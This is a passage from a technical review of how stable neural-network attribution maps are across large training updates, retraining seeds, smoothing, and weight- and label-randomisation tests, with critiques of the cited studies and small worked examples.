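| 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.075 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 | 0.485 | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 |

In the second row, the maps move almost as much at the end as at the start, but the point is still epoch 3. The point is epoch 3 whenever the first drift value is the highest and the last is the lowest, regardless of the order of the middle two. Dhayalkar also describes the rule in words, as drift staying below the threshold for consecutive epochs. Taken literally, that description would give epoch 4 for any steadily falling curve.

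The stabilisation point also depends on how long training lasts. If the run continued to ten epochs and drift kept falling, the median would be D₆ and it would move to epoch 6, even though the first five epochs were unchanged.

The third row is the most relevant to large updates. The largest change comes between epochs 3 and 4, after the maps have supposedly stabilised. The formula uses only two consecutive drift values, so it can miss a later jump.

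The stabilisation point is somewhat informative, because a steadily rising drift curve would have put it at epoch 2. Dhayalkar also plots the drift curves and describes them as dropping early and then staying low. These curves are better evidence than the stabilisation point, although five epochs is a short run. Choosing the threshold in advance, or taking it from a separate run, would avoid the problem of deriving it from the same run.

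### A planted shortcut

In another experiment, Dhayalkar gave the models a shortcut by adding a special token, different for each label, to the start of about 80 per cent of the training examples. The validation examples had no such tokens. Besides drift, he measured the share of attribution that fell on the planted token in 200 training examples that contained it.

This share peaked near epoch 3 in the runs he plots, while validation accuracy remained high. It is more informative than drift because it shows which feature gained attribution. Maps can settle as firmly on a spurious feature as on a core one, and the stabilisation point was again epoch 3 in every run, so it did not distinguish models trained with the shortcut from those trained without it.

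Peak validation accuracy was also 1.3 to 4.4 points lower with the planted tokens than without them, with the largest drop for DistilBERT on the question task. An engineer could take such a drop as some warning, but in practice would rarely have a clean version of the same data for comparison.

The experiment also assumes the maps are accurate. If the model had learned the token but gradient-times-input scored it too low, the share would understate the problem. Removing the token from those 200 examples and measuring the change in the output would have tested this assumption.

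### Chest X-rays before and after unfreezing

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps across a sharper change in training. They took three image networks trained on everyday photographs and retrained them to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten epochs, then unfroze the other layers and trained for ten more at a tenth of the learning rate.

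Maps from epoch 8 were compared with maps from epoch 19 on the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs. Images that a network got wrong at epoch 8 and right at epoch 19 therefore don't add to the measured change in the maps.

The maps came from LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Both methods combine the activations of a late layer with the gradients of the class score, so they highlight regions of an image rather than individual pixels. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to calculate one weight per channel. Neither is one of the three methods defined earlier, but both depend on gradients that an update can change.

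This table gives the average overlap between the two epochs' maps, followed by their ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

| Network | LayerCAM overlap | Grad-CAM++ overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 did under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody can call a network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They want journals to require results from at least two methods, and regulators to require makers of medical devices to specify which method they use.

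In Elangovan and Ting's results, correlation ranks the three networks in exactly the opposite order to overlap under both methods. They describe ResNet50V2 as unstable under both methods, but its maps changed least under both when measured by correlation. Anyone making a claim about stability therefore has to name the measure as well as the method.

Broad maps could explain why InceptionV3's maps overlap so much but correlate so weakly. If two unrelated maps each had seven-eighths of the image above the threshold, they would overlap by 0.78 on average. The study doesn't report how much of each image was above the threshold, so we can't tell how much of the 0.777 overlap comes from the maps' size alone.

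The reversal between methods is also less even than the averages suggest. The averages give rare classes extra weight, and tuberculosis accounts for more than half of the total despite making up only 4 per cent of the test images. Elangovan and Ting's statistical tests appear to count every image equally. In those comparisons, InceptionV3 led by only 0.019 under LayerCAM, which they call negligible, while DenseNet201 led by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. Much of DenseNet201's lead came from COVID-19 images, where its overlap was 0.818 and InceptionV3's was 0.404.

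Elangovan and Ting treat low overlap as a weakness because the predictions stayed correct. But a network can give the same correct answer for different reasons before and after training, as the cow example shows. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to 0.97 between the two epochs, so we would expect some of its maps to change. The study did not test whether the early or the late maps were more faithful.

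The study reports learning rates but not how far the weights moved, and the learning rate is a poor substitute here. When gradients are steady, Adam usually moves each weight by about the learning rate η, so a step that updates n weights has a length of about η√n. DenseNet201's final layer has roughly 10,000 weights, so a step at a learning rate of 0.0001 could be about 0.01 long. The full network has 18.3 million weights, so a step at a rate of 0.00001 could be about 0.04 long. Unfreezing the rest of the network may therefore have made each step about four times longer, even though the learning rate fell by a factor of ten.

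### A score for stability across checkpoints

ERI-M is Sengupta and colleagues' version of their stability score for successive checkpoints. The score is still 1/(1 + Δ), but Δ is now the average distance between the maps at consecutive checkpoints.

They prove a lower bound on this score. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance s never moves the map by more than L times s. If consecutive checkpoints are s apart on average, then

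ERI-M ≥ 1/(1 + Ls)

For integrated gradients (IG), the limit L on how far the map moves per unit of weight distance follows from how much the input gradient changes. For each feature, the difference between two checkpoints' IG maps is the input value minus the baseline value, times the average difference between the checkpoints' input gradients along the line from baseline to input. If the input gradient at every point on that line changes by at most K per unit of weight distance, L can be set to K times the length of the line.

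The bound is useful only for small steps. With L = 10, checkpoints that are 0.01 apart must score at least 0.91. If they are 1 apart, the bound falls to 0.09, which is only slightly stronger than knowing that every possible score is above zero. A large step could therefore change the map, but the bound doesn't imply that it must.

A more basic problem is that K may not exist. In the two-unit network from earlier, lowering the threshold b from 3.01 to 2.99 raises the input gradient for x₂ from 1 to 4, a change 150 times as large as the change in b. A smaller step across the same point would give an even higher ratio, so no finite K can bound the change. IG itself changes gradually in that network, so it could still satisfy a bound of this form for other reasons, but in the version without biases IG jumps too. Sengupta and colleagues assume that the input gradient changes smoothly with the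 weights, yet several of the networks they tested use ReLU units.

Averaging can also hide the effect of a spike. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, and the map moves by 0.01 between each consecutive pair except one, where it moves by 1. The score is 0.94, compared with 0.99 without the jump. Reporting the largest distance alongside the average would make the jump obvious.

The checkpoint experiments are hard to interpret because the main results label the values as drift, where higher is worse, while the appendix treats the same values as stability scores, where higher is better. For integrated gradients (IG), the values are 0.68 for a network that classifies brain recordings, 0.32 for one that recognises human activities from motion sensors, and 0.93 for one that forecasts electricity load in Norway. The activity network therefore had either the most stable maps of the three or the least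 stable, depending on which reading is correct.

The values for the three networks may be cosine similarities, in which case higher means more stable. For SHAP, another attribution method, the activity network has a value of −0.29. Neither a distance nor 1/(1 + Δ) can be negative, but a cosine similarity can. In a later experiment, Sengupta and colleagues also use the cosine similarity between average maps instead of their own definition of ERI-M.

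In that later experiment, Sengupta and colleagues trained a network to forecast electricity load, repeating the training from ten random starts. The similarity between successive checkpoints was mostly between 0.80 and 0.98, and it varied less between runs in the second half of training. They suggest using this similarity to choose among checkpoints with nearly equal loss. They say this choice matched the checkpoint with the lowest loss in seven of the ten runs, but the results they list show a match in only six.

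Comparing average maps can also hide drift. Suppose the maps for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an update swaps them. The average map is (0.5, 0.5) both times, so the cosine similarity between the averages is 1, even though both individual maps have changed completely. It is safer to compare the maps for each input and then average the similarities, as Dhayalkar does.

### When a map ought to move

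ERI-M gives higher scores to maps that stay the same, which suits small updates that don't change the network's behaviour. In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) instead expect maps to change during training, because an untrained network can't classify anything and has to learn to.

They combine two measures, both based on SSIM. Consistency is the similarity of maps when a change to the image, such as flipping it or adjusting its contrast, leaves the prediction the same. (For a flip, they flip the map back before comparing.) Sensitivity is 1 minus the similarity when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier checkpoint. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

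COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A constant map has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so it scores 0, whereas ERI-M would give it a perfect 1.

Daroya and colleagues use checkpoints from real training because they doubt anyone can predict how a map should respond when an experimenter randomises part of a network. They tested seven attribution methods on five image datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers. Grad-CAM, the simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM++, had the highest overall score, 64.7 per cent, followed by a variant of IG at 63.2 and ordinary IG at 61.3. These differences are much smaller than those between networks. On one satellite image dataset, for example, IG scored 46 per cent with ResNet50 and 68 per cent with a vision transformer.

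Daroya and colleagues also compared each checkpoint's map with the fully trained network's map. For Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, the similarity to the final map rose with the checkpoint's accuracy. They take this as evidence that these maps reflect what the network has learned. But later checkpoints tend to be both more accurate and closer to the final weights, so the similarity could rise even if the maps had little to do with accuracy.

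A loss spike could help distinguish between these two explanations, because accuracy can fall sharply during a spike and then recover. If the maps depend on what the network can do, they should move away from the final map during the spike and back towards it afterwards. If similarity to the final map depends mainly on the time left in training, it should keep rising through the spike. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart would be enough to test this.

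The score's sensitivity measure includes a pair of checkpoints only if the network's prediction for the image has changed. In the cow example, it would leave out a network that switches from relying on the animal to relying on the grass but still answers "cow". For the pairs it includes, any change in the map raises sensitivity, even random noise. The measure therefore tests whether a map responds to a changed network, but not whether it responds correctly.

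In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, outside knowledge helps to interpret the change in the maps. A small network learns to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1, which loosely means whether the curve's equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions in fractions. The inputs are 1,229 numbers for each curve, one for every prime below 10,000. The average values for the two classes differ most at small primes, so most of the useful information should be there.

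Each map shows the input gradient averaged over the test curves assigned to one class. The maps changed early on from noise to a smooth pattern, and by the seventh epoch the largest scores were concentrated at small primes. This drift was substantial, and a score that rewarded stability would have penalized it, even though it moved the maps towards the part of the input with the strongest known signal.

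The tutorial cautions that the network gives weight to the region where mathematicians already knew the signal was strong, which doesn't show that it found the pattern independently. Each map is also averaged over many curves and rescaled so that its largest score is 1, so it can't show changes in the maps for individual curves or in the overall size of the gradients. With about 14,000 training curves in batches of 512, an epoch is only about 27 updates, which is unusually fine detail but still too coarse to isolate one update.

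### Relating drift to the size of the change

None of these studies compares how far the maps moved with how far the weights moved. So if a map moves further across a spike than across an ordinary epoch, it is unclear whether the spike disturbed the map in some special way or the network simply changed more.

One way to adjust for this is to divide the drift D by the distance between the two sets of weights:

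drift per unit of weight change = D / ‖w′ − w‖

Another is to divide by the average change in the network's output over the probe set:

drift per unit of output change = D / average |f′(x) − f(x)|

To illustrate these ratios, the next table compares two updates to the two-unit network, both of which lower the threshold b by the same amount. The first update switches on the second unit at the input (1, 1), and the second lowers b further while that unit stays on. The map columns give the distance each map moves.

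| Update | Weight change | Output change | Change in gradient-times-input | Change in IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b from 3.3 to 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| b from 2.7 to 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

When the first update switched the unit on, the gradient-times-input map moved 10 times as much as the output. It did not move in the second update. The IG map moved exactly as much as the output in both updates, because only the score for x₂ changes in this network and completeness forces that change to match the change in output.

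But a high ratio of map drift to output change doesn't prove that a map is wrong. When the weights for animal and grass swap in the cow example, the IG map moves by 0.94 but no training output changes, so the ratio is infinite even though both maps are faithful. This happens because the probe set contains only training photographs, none of which has just one of the two features. Adding photographs of cows on sand and empty pastures would reveal the output change and make the ratio finite.

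Dividing drift by weight change has a different weakness, because the size of an update is a poor predictor of its effect. In the two-weight chain, the weights (1.6, 0.625) and (0.625, 1.6) are about 1.4 apart but give the same map. The weights of a large network can move in many directions without changing its output, and an update mostly along those directions will have low drift per unit of weight change regardless of how the features that matter change.

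Both ratios also tend to fall as steps get larger, because most drift measures have a maximum. Drift based on rank correlation can't exceed 2, so a step 100 times the usual length can't produce 100 times the usual drift if the usual drift is above 0.02. A spike could then look harmless just because its weight change is so large.

We could avoid this problem by matching instead of dividing. We would compare the drift across a spike with the drift over two stretches of ordinary training, one that moved the weights equally far and one that changed the outputs equally. If the maps moved about as far in the matched stretches, the spike affected them only through the amount of change it caused. If they moved much further across the spike, either the network switched features or the attribution method was too sensitive to the change. To tell which, we would need inputs for which the features predict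 different outputs.

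## How far maps differ between separately trained networks

Comparing a large update with ordinary stretches of the same run can show that the maps changed unusually much for that run. But maps also change when we retrain the network with a new random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its batches. Suppose the maps before and after a large update have a rank correlation of 0.7, while maps from two networks trained with different seeds and no large updates typically have a correlation of 0.5. The update then changed the maps less than retraining typically would. The change could still matter to someone who relies on that particular network, but it would be weak evidence that the large update led training to an unusual result.

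None of the studies that measure this seed-to-seed variation isolates a large update. They compare finished networks.

### Equal labels, unrelated gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated input gradients almost everywhere. Their theorem covers binary classifiers, which label an input x by the sign of a score h(x). For any function g that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded above and below, there is a classifier with the same labels as h whose input gradient equals that of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily narrow band around the boundary between the classes.

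To build this classifier, Black and colleagues add a constant to g where the label is positive, so that g stays above zero, and subtract a constant where the label is negative, so that g stays below zero. These shifts don't change the gradient. The shifted pieces don't meet at the boundary, so inside the band the researchers multiply each piece by a factor that falls from 1 at the band's edge to 0 at the boundary.

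For example, let x₁ (the animal) and x₂ (the grass) range from −1 to 1, and let the label be "cow" whenever x₁ is positive. The simplest score is x₁ itself, with an input gradient of (1, 0). If we choose g = x₂ and a band that extends 0.1 to either side of the boundary, the new score outside the band is

x₂ + 1.1 if x₁ > 0.1

x₂ − 1.1 if x₁ < −0.1

Changing the grass can never change this classifier's label, but outside the band its input gradient is (0, 1), which attributes the output entirely to the grass.

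IG can avoid this problem if the line from the baseline reaches the boundary. For the input (0.5, 0.5) and a baseline of (0, 0), gradient-times-input is (0, 0.5), but IG is (1.15, 0.45) and ranks the animal first. With a baseline of (0.2, 0), the whole line lies on the "cow" side, outside the band, and IG also gives (0, 0.5).

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it. It also requires only that the two classifiers' labels match. Their losses could still be quite different, because the loss depends on the scores. Even so, the theorem shows that equal accuracy before and after a large update doesn't imply that the maps are the same.

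### Differences between retrained networks

Black and colleagues also measured how much input gradients vary in practice. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks that differed only in their random seed and another 500 that differed only in which single training example they left out. They compared the networks' maps for the same test examples and, for reference, maps for different test examples within one network. The table gives the average rank correlations.

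| Dataset | Different examples, same network | Same example, different seeds | Same example, one training example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Seizure | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On the seizure data, changing the seed altered the map almost as much as switching to a different example. On German Credit, two networks shared on average just over one of their five most important features. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in the networks' predictions, since for 57 per cent of the German Credit test examples, at least two networks predicted different labels.

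The last column is the most relevant to large updates. Leaving out one example is a tiny change, but it lowered the correlation below 0.6 on two of the datasets. If we trained twice from the same checkpoint, once with a large update and once without, the two runs' maps might differ just as much for reasons unrelated to the update's size. We would need a third run, with a small and harmless change at the same step, to show how much of the difference the large update caused.

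Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, studied the same problem in image networks. They trained 30 networks with different seeds and calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each image: the size of the average map divided by the size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means that the networks' maps have less in common than they have differences. These are the average ratios for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

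| Attribution method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| IG | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 |

If the maps are all about the same length, a ratio of r implies an average cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²) between two networks' maps. On Imagenette, this similarity is about 0.26 for the input gradient and 0.33 for IG. IG maps from two separately trained networks are therefore only weakly similar pixel by pixel, even though the networks have similar accuracy.

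Grad-CAM does much better, but the ratio may overstate its consistency because Grad-CAM usually keeps only positive scores, which can't cancel out to zero when averaged. Even if every score were a random number between 0 and 1, the ratio would be about 1.7.

The starting weights may cause only a small part of the noise. When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights, the average ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. If the effects of the starting weights and of random batches add up, the starting weights account for roughly an eighth of the variance between maps. Most of the variation would then arise during training, which is when large updates occur.

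The experiments don't show whether larger updates increase this variation. When Woerl and colleagues repeated their main experiment with SGD, the ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for Adam, but the learning-rate schedule also changed and the SGD networks were slightly less accurate. The ratio also depended on the network's design. It rose with width and fell with depth, and adding ReLU units or max-pooling reduced it sharply. Any estimate of seed-to-seed variation should therefore come from the same kind of network as the one with the large update.

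### Stable rankings from unstable maps

Combining maps from many images can give much more stable results. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which divides each image into blocks and ranks the blocks by their average attribution, using Grad-CAM by default. It then takes each block's median rank over the whole test set.

OSCAR compares these rankings across three networks: the network under test, one trained for the same task on more balanced data, and one trained to predict an attribute such as gender. It measures the partial correlation between the tested network's ranking and the gender network's, controlling for the balanced network's. A high value means the tested network may be using gender as a shortcut. For ResNet50 classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, the partial correlation was about 0.96, and it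 changed very little when Achara and colleagues retrained all three networks with different seeds.

The measure was stable but still responded to changes in the training data. As Achara and colleagues added training photographs that broke the link between gender and hair colour, the partial correlation for faces fell from strongly positive to negative. Averaging over images removes noise specific to each image but preserves a tendency to favour one feature across the whole dataset. A similar summary might therefore detect a shift in attribution from animal to grass that is hard to see in any one map.

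However, all of these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so they had less room to differ across seeds than networks trained from scratch. A stable correlation between two networks' rankings doesn't guarantee that either ranking is stable, since both could change together. The method also requires each block to show roughly the same thing in every image. Cows can stand anywhere in a photograph, so we would have to add up the scores for the animal and the background separately instead of using fixed blocks.

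### Why correlated features change places

When two features carry almost the same information, training may barely favour one over the other. Caraker and colleagues base their impossibility result on this case. Suppose the desired output is x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.98. If one linear network learns the weights (1.2, 0.8) and another learns (0.8, 1.2), each has a mean squared error of 0.0016, about 0.04 per cent of the desired output's variance.

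If an attribution method can rank features in opposite orders for two good networks, no ranking can be faithful, stable and free of ties all at once, as in the example where animal and grass swap places. The result assumes nothing else about the attribution method.

Caraker and colleagues also make the stronger claim that each order should appear in half of all training runs. This requires the two features to be interchangeable in the data and the training procedure to have no built-in bias toward either. Animal and grass probably don't meet these conditions. If grass is easier to learn, most seeds may produce networks that rely on it, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that a network uses the core feature.

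Their measurements on breast cancer data show that correlation alone does not determine whether two features change order in importance rankings. Across 50 tree-based models, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48 per cent of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2 per cent.

### Do the premises hold for IG?

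The basic contradiction applies to IG. With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG scores at the input (1, 1) are (1.2, 0.8) for one network and (0.8, 1.2) for the other, so no fixed ranking of the two features can be faithful to both networks.

The half-and-half claim needs more care because Caraker and colleagues define importance as a non-negative score for the whole model, whereas IG gives positive and negative scores for one input. We could average the absolute IG scores over the data, but the baseline would also have to treat the two features alike. With a baseline of (0, 1), the two networks' IG scores at (1, 1) become (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0). x₁ ranks first in both, but only because x₂ has the same value in the baseline as in the input.

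The symmetry argument also requires that for every possible network, a copy with the two features swapped is also possible. This is true of a fully connected network because we can swap the weights attached to the two inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so we generally can't swap two pixels this way. The argument therefore applies better to tabular data than to images, although the basic contradiction still holds for any two image networks that disagree.

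Caraker and colleagues tested 20 fully connected networks on the breast cancer data, using SHAP instead of IG. Of 435 pairs of features, 87 per cent changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. When they reran SHAP on one fixed network with different random samples, only 11 per cent did, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. But each seed used a different split between training and test data, which probably inflated the 87 per cent figure. In a check on tree-based models, fixing the split reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37 to 23 per cent.

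### A test on a language model

Caraker and colleagues also looked for this instability in the language model DistilBERT. They made ten copies and added random noise to the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. They ranked the tokens in ten sentences by how much attention each received. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.637.

This result concerns attention scores, not IG scores. A token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output much, and attention scores don't satisfy completeness. Caraker and colleagues describe the test as suggestive evidence, not as an extension of their theorem.

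The noise also approximates training poorly. When they fine-tuned the model on film reviews with five seeds, the average correlation was 0.956 after one epoch and 0.965 after three. They estimate that fine-tuning moved each weight by about 0.001, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02. A large update might move the weights as far as the noise did, but in a direction set by the parameter gradient instead of at random. The figure of 0.637 therefore shows that a large change in the weights can reorder attention scores, but it can't be used to predict what a large update would do to an IG map.

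### Averaging over networks

The most direct way to reduce seed-to-seed variation is to train several networks and average their maps. If the variation is independent between networks, averaging n maps divides it by √n. Woerl and colleagues use this rule to estimate that averaging maps from 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and from 50 networks by a factor of about seven.

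Black and colleagues combined averaging with a vote on the label. Their "selective ensemble" abstains from predicting a label unless the leading one wins by a statistically significant margin. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, an ensemble of five networks always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance one time in sixteen. With two classes, an ensemble of ten needs at least nine votes for the same label. Ensembles of 20 abstained on less than 4 per cent of test examples in every dataset except German Credit, and when they predicted labels for the same example, the labels always matched. Averaging also roughly doubled the agreement between maps on the main measures.

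Some features are so close in importance that ranking them reliably takes far more networks. Caraker and colleagues found that the order of the two measures of tumour size differed in 45 per cent of comparisons between single models, 30 per cent between averages of 25 models, and none between averages of 50. But they had only 50 models in total, so the averages of 50 probably all used the same models, and the order could not differ. Their formula gives an estimate of about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5 per cent.

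Averaging maps over seeds takes too much compute for most large models. The average can show what a training procedure usually produces, but to explain what happened to one network, we need that network's own map. Suppose 15 networks all have the map (1, 0) for animal and grass, and a large update changes one network's map to (0, 1). The average moves only to (0.93, 0.07), even though that network has switched features completely.

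### Smoothing the map

Smoothing takes much less computation because it needs only one network. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) analysed SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input. Their stability error measures how much changing one training example can alter a map's distance from the average map over many training sets. They proved an upper limit on this error that falls as the width σ of the noise increases.

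The proof assumes that the learning rate at step t is at most c/t, for some constant c, and that the size of the parameter gradient has a fixed limit. The maximum update size therefore shrinks as training goes on, which rules out an unusually large update late in the run.

We could try to cover late updates by choosing a very large c, but then the benefit of smoothing almost disappears. The limit is proportional to

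σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

where β measures how quickly the parameter gradient can change as the weights move. If βc is 1, doubling the noise lowers the limit by 29 per cent. A learning rate of 0.01 at step 100,000 requires c to be at least 1,000. With β = 1, doubling the noise would then lower the limit by less than 0.1 per cent.

Experiments on smoothing have given mixed results. Ye and Farnia found that it made maps more stable under changes to the training data, the training algorithm and the network's architecture. But when Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to IG, the signal-to-noise ratio across seeds rose only slightly for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, from 0.74 to 0.79, and fell from 0.58 to 0.47 for the deeper ResNet101 on Imagenette. They tested IG with and without SmoothGrad on different subsets of images, so small differences may not mean much, but smoothing didn't remove most of the variation.

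Smoothing can also hide a real change in the network. Suppose the output is x₁, the strength of the animal, and an update changes it to x₁ + |x₂ − 1|. The output now rises whenever x₂, the strength of the grass, differs from its usual value of 1. In a photograph with x₂ = 1.1, removing the grass used to have no effect, but now it raises the output by 0.9.

The input gradient for the grass rises from 0 to 1, so the plain map shows a change. Smoothing averages this slope with the slope of −1 on the other side of x₂ = 1. The smoothed score for the grass is 0.68 with a noise width of 0.1 and 0.16 with a width of 0.5. At the larger width, the smoothed map therefore looks almost the same before and after the update. IG with a baseline of zero gives the grass a score of −0.9, which matches the effect of removing it.

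Ye and Farnia acknowledge a trade-off between stability and what they call fidelity, the closeness of the smoothed map to the original one. They prove an upper limit on the gap between the two maps that grows in proportion to σ. They suggest that people looking for errors in a network should put fidelity first, and that advice applies to anyone checking a network after a large update.

### Training smoother networks

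Another option is to change how the network is trained. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal feature maps. Their reasoning starts from a single-layer network, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. If the input moves by a distance d, the input gradient changes by at most

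max|H″| × ‖w‖² × d

and the IG map, with baseline x′, changes by at most

(max|H′| × ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − x′‖) × d

Here H′ is the slope of the activation function and H″ is its curvature. Both limits fall when the curvature or the weights are smaller, so training for smoothness should make maps more stable.

Bhusal and colleagues tested three kinds of training on three image datasets. Their main measure of instability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, and lower values mean more stable maps.

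| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| IG instability, FashionMNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| IG instability, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| IG instability, Imagenette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

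Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and less sensitive to input noise, but less stable by this measure. Blurring restored some of the stability, though ordinary training still gave the most stable maps on all three datasets and much higher accuracy. In a study, 65 participants found the maps from the blurred networks more trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but does not show that they are faithful to the networks.

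These experiments changed the input, not the seed or the weights. We can extend the single-layer argument to an update that changes the weights by Δw. If H′ and H″ are bounded, the input gradient changes by at most

max|H′| × ‖Δw‖ + max|H″| × ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × ‖Δw‖

where w is the weights before the update. Lower curvature shrinks only the second term, which covers the sudden changes that occur when a unit switches on or off. In a linear network the second term is zero, but the input gradient still changes by exactly Δw if H(z) = z. A smoother network could therefore make maps less jumpy after a large update without hiding a real change in the weights, but Bhusal and colleagues' results suggest that it may cost a good deal of accuracy.

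## Tests that randomise the weights or the labels

A map can also stay the same across a large update because the attribution method barely depends on the network's weights. The extreme case is an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using a network. Its output stays the same however the network changes, so it can't be used to learn what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that edge-detector images closely resemble some popular attribution maps, and they designed two tests to find methods with the same weakness.

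Both tests change the network so drastically that a useful map should change too. These experiments used ordinary training, so the results don't directly concern large updates. But if a method's maps barely change when the weights are randomised, they can't show how an update changed the network.

### The two procedures

The first test computes maps for a trained network, replaces learned weights with random numbers, and computes the maps again. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started at the output layer and worked back towards the input, leaving each layer randomised as they moved to the next. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others. This shows which layers a map depends on.

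The second test trains new networks on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten three may be labelled "seven". These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared the networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

The second test compares two separately trained networks, so some of the difference between their maps may not come from the labels. Woerl and colleagues found that even networks trained on the same correct labels can have only weakly similar IG maps. Training a third network on the true labels with a new seed would show how much of the difference comes from retraining alone.

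To compare maps, Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, SSIM, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges. All four measures were close to zero when they compared a real map with random noise. But noise multiplied by the input gives quite different results, as the next experiments show.

### Results by method

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
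|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Map still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient-times-input and IG | Signs change, shape of the input remains | Signs change, shape of the input remains |

Guided Backpropagation computes an input gradient but drops the negative values each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit. It became popular because its maps are cleaner than plain gradient maps. But for a hand X-ray, the map from a trained network was almost indistinguishable from the map from the same network with all its weights randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed this test.

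*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation for why the map hardly changes when the upper layers have random weights. Dropping the negative values leaves roughly a weighted average of the weights of the units the input has activated. Randomising the upper layers changes the network's decision, but the input still activates the same units in the layers below.

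Even the plain gradient can trace edges when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter across an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine units, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area these units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient and only pixels near an edge stand out.

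In *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients*, Rahman, Lewis and Plis (2022) doubt that this applies to deep, well-trained networks. They placed objects from ImageNet photographs on a black-and-white checkerboard. The gradient and IG maps from a trained Inception v3 highlighted the objects and not the checkerboard, although the checkerboard had the sharpest edges in the image.

### Multiplying by the input

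Gradient-times-input and IG with a zero baseline both multiply a slope by the pixel's value. This carries the shape of the input into the map, whatever the weights are. Consider an image of six pixels and two networks whose input gradients are unrelated:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Input gradient, first network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
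| Input gradient, second network | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input, first network | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
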